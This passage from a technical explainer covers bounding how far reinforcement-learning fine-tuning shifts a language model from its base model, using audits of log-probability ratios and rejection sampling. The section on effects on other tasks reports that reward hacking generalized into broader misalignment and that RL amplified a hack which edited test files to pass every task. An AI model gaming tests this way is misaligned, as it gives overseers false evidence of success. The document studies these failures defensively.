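Whether training increases or decreases an error's share depends on the training settings and on the base model's answers. At the selected Adam step size, the ten runs with an error accepted on every prompt ended with shares between 2% and 56%, and the median was below the base model's share. At the two largest step sizes, even the error accepted on a single prompt grew in every run. A wrong answer grows if enough of its probability, weighted by overlap, lies on prompts where the filter accepts it. In a base model that gave the same wrong answer on every prompt, training suppressed that answer whenever the filter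 rejected it on some prompts.

This suggests first fixing the checker errors that the model repeats across prompts. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of accepted errors. Removing the repeated error left true accuracy 8 points higher than removing scattered ones, and 38 points higher at the larger step size.

A KL penalty moved training back toward the ideal filter but also removed the useful suppression. With a single accepting prompt, a strong penalty eliminated the change in the wrong answers' share and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

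All these results come from reinforcement learning on a tiny network with planted errors. They show that departures from the ideal filter can be large in either direction, but not how large they would be in a language model.

### Effects on other tasks

Under exact fitting, a prompt outside the loop keeps its base distribution, so its computed W is 1. Real training can also change behavior on these prompts. For example, Zhong and colleagues' mathematics training lowered scores on medical questions.

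Reward hacking can spread in the same way. Li and colleagues cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that reward hacking learned in production reinforcement learning generalized into broader misalignment. They also cite Khalifa and colleagues (2026), who found that reinforcement learning amplified a hack introduced by a trace of contaminated training data. That hack edited the test file, so it worked on every task, which resembles the universally accepted error in the multiplication experiment.

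Other evidence suggests less spread. A 2026 study by Zhang compared leaky and strengthened programming tests and found that the trained model's wrong programs were mostly ones the base model already wrote. Its accepted errors were specific to each task. Li and colleagues propose that this difference explains the conflicting results, but they have not tested this on those models. Until someone does, a developer who suspects reward hacking should also audit prompts and tasks outside the training set.

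### Sampling noise

Finite samples can break the bound even without generalization or a filter. If a rare answer enters a batch by chance, a model fitted exactly to that batch will produce it far too often. A small stored set of base-model answers causes the same problem.

A weaker form of the original guarantee still holds. An answer's probability after a round, averaged over all the batches the developers might have drawn, is at most K times its previous value. This limits the harm expected before the run begins, but the harm from the particular model the run produces can be far above that limit.

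Repeatedly training a model on its own samples also reduces variety. Huang, Yan and colleagues study self-distillation in which a model trains on all of its own samples, with no filter. To first order, each answer's average probability stays the same from step to step. But the expected entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability, falls whenever the updates vary, provided entropy is strictly concave along the possible update paths. When they trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on its own answers to grade-school mathematics questions, entropy fluctuated between steps but declined over time.

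If the model exactly fits the n samples used in each round, the chance that two independent answers differ is multiplied by 1 − 1/n per round on average. With 100 samples per round, this chance halves in about 69 rounds.

Some loss of variety comes from the training method itself rather than from noise. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville, 2026) examines a method in which a copy of the model is given one correct answer and then guides training on the others. The copy favors answers similar to the one it was given, so the method's optimum can favor common correct answers over equally correct rare ones. A W computed from the pass/fail check alone doesn't include this extra selection.

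### Auditing the final model

The audit measures the trained model directly, whatever caused it to change:

1. Choose prompts from the loop, and others from outside it.
2. Sample complete answers from the final model, using the settings planned for deployment.
3. For each answer, add up the log-probabilities of its tokens under the final model, including the token that ends the answer. Do the same for the identical text under the base model.
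4. Subtract the second total from the first to get ln p_final(x) − ln p0(x).
5. Report the mean, which estimates the KL divergence, and the largest values, which give evidence about W. Read the answers that have the largest values.

Sampling settings affect the result. A low temperature makes likely tokens even likelier, which raises the ratio for answers made up of those tokens. The final model's log-probabilities must therefore be computed at the temperature used in deployment, and the base model's with the settings that define p0. Both totals should also come from the same software, because small numerical errors accumulate. Independent errors of 0.01 nats per token add up to about 1.4 nats over 20,000 tokens.

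To see why the mean is insufficient, suppose the toy developers run one top-fifth round and expect W = 5. Similar answers to other prompts cause fine-tuning to overshoot, and answer A, with its invented source, ends up with a probability of 30%. B, C and D get 20% each, E gets 5%, F 2%, G and H 1% each, and I and J 0.5% each. The KL divergence is 1.58 nats, slightly below the 1.61 nats of an exactly fitted round. But the log ratio of A is ln 30, or 3.40, so W is 30. The mean looks normal even though nearly a third of sampled answers have this log ratio.

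#### What the largest value means

Barring numerical error, a single answer with a ratio above W proves that the model has broken the bound. Finding no such answer in a sample doesn't prove that the model is within the bound, because the sample may not include the answer with the largest ratio. The largest observed ratio is therefore only a lower estimate of the true maximum. For example, if training raises an answer's probability from one in a trillion to one in a million, its ratio is 1,000,000, but 1,000 samples from the trained model will miss it 99.9% of the time.

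If none of N independent samples exceeds W, developers can say with 95% confidence that the final model gives such answers less than about 3/N of its probability on the tested mix of prompts. Call that limit δ. Splitting the answers into those below and above W gives, for one prompt,

expected cost ≤ W × (base model's expected cost) + δ × (largest possible cost).

The same inequality holds on average over a mix of prompts. With 3,000 clean samples, δ is about 0.1%. The extra term is small for ordinary mistakes, but it makes the bound useless for harms with no practical upper limit. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) proves a similar bound for models whose log ratios usually stay close to the KL divergence, with an added δ for the exceptions.

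A large ratio doesn't always mean a harmful change. Suppose the base model spreads 10% of its probability evenly over 1,000 wordings of a correct explanation, and the final model puts that whole 10% on one of them. That wording is now 1,000 times as likely, but the explanation is just as common as before. The ratio for any *kind* of answer can't exceed the largest ratio among its wordings, so the audit is conservative. Developers can compare how often a kind of answer appears in samples from both models, but only for kinds they have thought to look for.

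### The effect of answer length

A W of 10 allows a log ratio of up to 2.3 nats over an entire answer, so the average log ratio allowed per token is smaller for longer answers.

| Answer length | Average nats per token at W = 10 | Average nats per token at W = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens | 0.023 | 0.069 |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.0023 | 0.0069 |
| 20,000 tokens | 0.00012 | 0.00035 |

Researchers often report KL divergence per token, which can make a large change over a long answer look small. Chen and colleagues report between 0.010 and 0.077 nats per token for their iterated runs on Qwen3-4B, measured from a starting model that had already been post-trained. Before their training, the model's answers to competition mathematics problems averaged about 19,800 tokens.

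Multiplying these figures gives about 200 to 1,500 nats per answer. The estimate is rough because the lengths and divergences may come from different prompts, but even 200 nats implies a W of at least about 10^87. The lowest figure also comes from a method designed to reduce drift.

Much of this change may be harmless, such as different wording or a longer chain of reasoning. These runs were designed to improve mathematics scores, with no attempt to keep W small. But a KL divergence of 0.01 per token doesn't justify describing a run like this as close to a quantilizer. For answers of this length, a W of 10 would require an average KL divergence per token nearly 90 times smaller.

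### Enforcing a bound by rejecting samples

If the audit finds a ratio that is too high, developers can correct the output distribution without retraining. For each prompt, they choose a positive number C and repeat two steps:

1. Draw a complete answer x from the final model.
2. Accept it with probability min(1, C × p0(x)/p_final(x)). Otherwise, discard it and draw again.

The chance that one attempt draws x *and* accepts it is

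p_final(x) × min(1, C × p0(x)/p_final(x)) = min(p_final(x), C × p0(x)).

Let a be the sum of this quantity over all answers, which is the acceptance rate. The distribution of accepted answers is

min(p_final(x), C × p0(x)) / a ≤ (C/a) × p0(x).

W is at most C/a. The bound divides by a because discarding some answers makes the remaining ones more likely. If C is 10 and half the draws are accepted, W can be as high as 20.

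In the overshooting toy model, C = 3 restores the intended bound of 5.

| Answer | Base model | Fine-tuned model | 3 × base | Drawn and accepted | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 30% | 3% | 3% | 5% |
| B | 4% | 20% | 12% | 12% | 20% |
| C | 5% | 20% | 15% | 15% | 25% |
| D | 10% | 20% | 30% | 20% | 33.3% |
| E to J together | 80% | 10% | 240% | 10% | 16.7% |

The accepted shares add up to 60%, so W is 3/0.6 = 5, and each final answer takes 1.67 draws on average. The mean proxy reward falls from 8.3 to 7.7, but the mean true value rises from 2.3 to 6.7. The expected damage from the invented source falls from 6 points to 1 point, which is five times the base model's expected damage.

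Lowering C tightens the bound but causes more rejections. It can't restore answers that training has eliminated. After three exact rounds, the toy model produces only answer A, so every accepted answer is still A and W stays at 100.

Developers usually have to estimate the acceptance rate a from samples, and overestimating it understates W. They can avoid this by making one attempt and returning a fresh base-model answer if that attempt is rejected. The probability of x is then at most C × p0(x) + (1 − a) × p0(x), so W never exceeds C + 1, whatever a is. In the toy model with C = 4, this fallback gives an actual W of 4.3 and lowers the mean proxy reward to 7.1.

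#### Copyright protection and later uses

Vyas and colleagues developed this acceptance rule to stop generative models from copying protected works. They compare a model with "safe" models trained without a given work. To avoid training a safe model for every work, they split the data in two and train a model on each half, so a work that appears only once is missing from one model's training data. A sampled output has to pass the test against both models. They prove the C/a bound in logarithmic form and show that rejection changes the probability of any event by at most 1 − a.

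In one experiment, they added many copies of two images to CIFAR-10 and trained an image generator on the modified dataset. The generator often reproduced the two images. Using a version of the rule with a hard cutoff, they rejected 3.5% of samples and found neither image among 2,000 accepted ones. The guaranteed bound on the ratio was very loose, about 2^501, but the copied images had far larger log ratios than ordinary ones. Rejection can therefore remove extreme outliers even when the formal bound is weak.

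*Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, a 2025 paper on copyright protection, proves that a model can satisfy this definition and still enable verbatim copying, because the guarantee doesn't cover many prompts used together. Taylor warns of the same gap in the quantilizer guarantee for repeated games.

Two later methods apply rejection to safety more broadly. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) samples outputs from a group of models and tends to reject those to which too few of the models assign high probability. If it has accepted nothing after a set number of attempts, it returns no answer. This helps if enough of the models are safe, even if nobody knows which ones.

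In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) cap the ratio to a trusted model at C, which they choose using data from earlier, controlled rounds. They start with a small C and raise it as long as the estimated risk, plus an allowance for the next unseen case, stays within the user's limit. This links C to a measured harm, whereas the quantilizer bound doesn't require measuring harm.

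Prinster and colleagues tested the method over repeated rounds of DPO with a 14-million-parameter model that designed 32-token sequences. Without the method, more than 80% of the sequences soon violated the task's constraints. The method kept violations near the chosen rate, and moderate limits slightly improved the designs by wasting fewer trials. But they estimate the largest possible weight from the largest one in a sample, and this estimate can be too low for the same reason as in the audit.

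#### Costs and limits

The average number of draws per answer is 1/a, and the base model must remain available to score every draw. Both models must score the whole answer before the user sees any of it, so the text can't be shown as the model writes it. Testing each token separately would avoid the delay but lose the bound, because the per-token factors multiply.

Rejection also loses some of the reward gained in training. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the expected loss is at most (1 − a) × R. This loss is small when few answers exceed the cap, but rejection becomes impractical when almost all of them do. If typical log ratios are near 200 nats and C is 10, the acceptance rate is around 10^−86. Falling back to the base model would keep the answers within the bound, but almost all of them would then come from the base model.

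The protection is part of the sampling procedure, so anyone who has the weights can skip it. Developers could build the limit into the weights by fine-tuning the model on accepted answers, but the new model may again depart from its target and would need its own audit.
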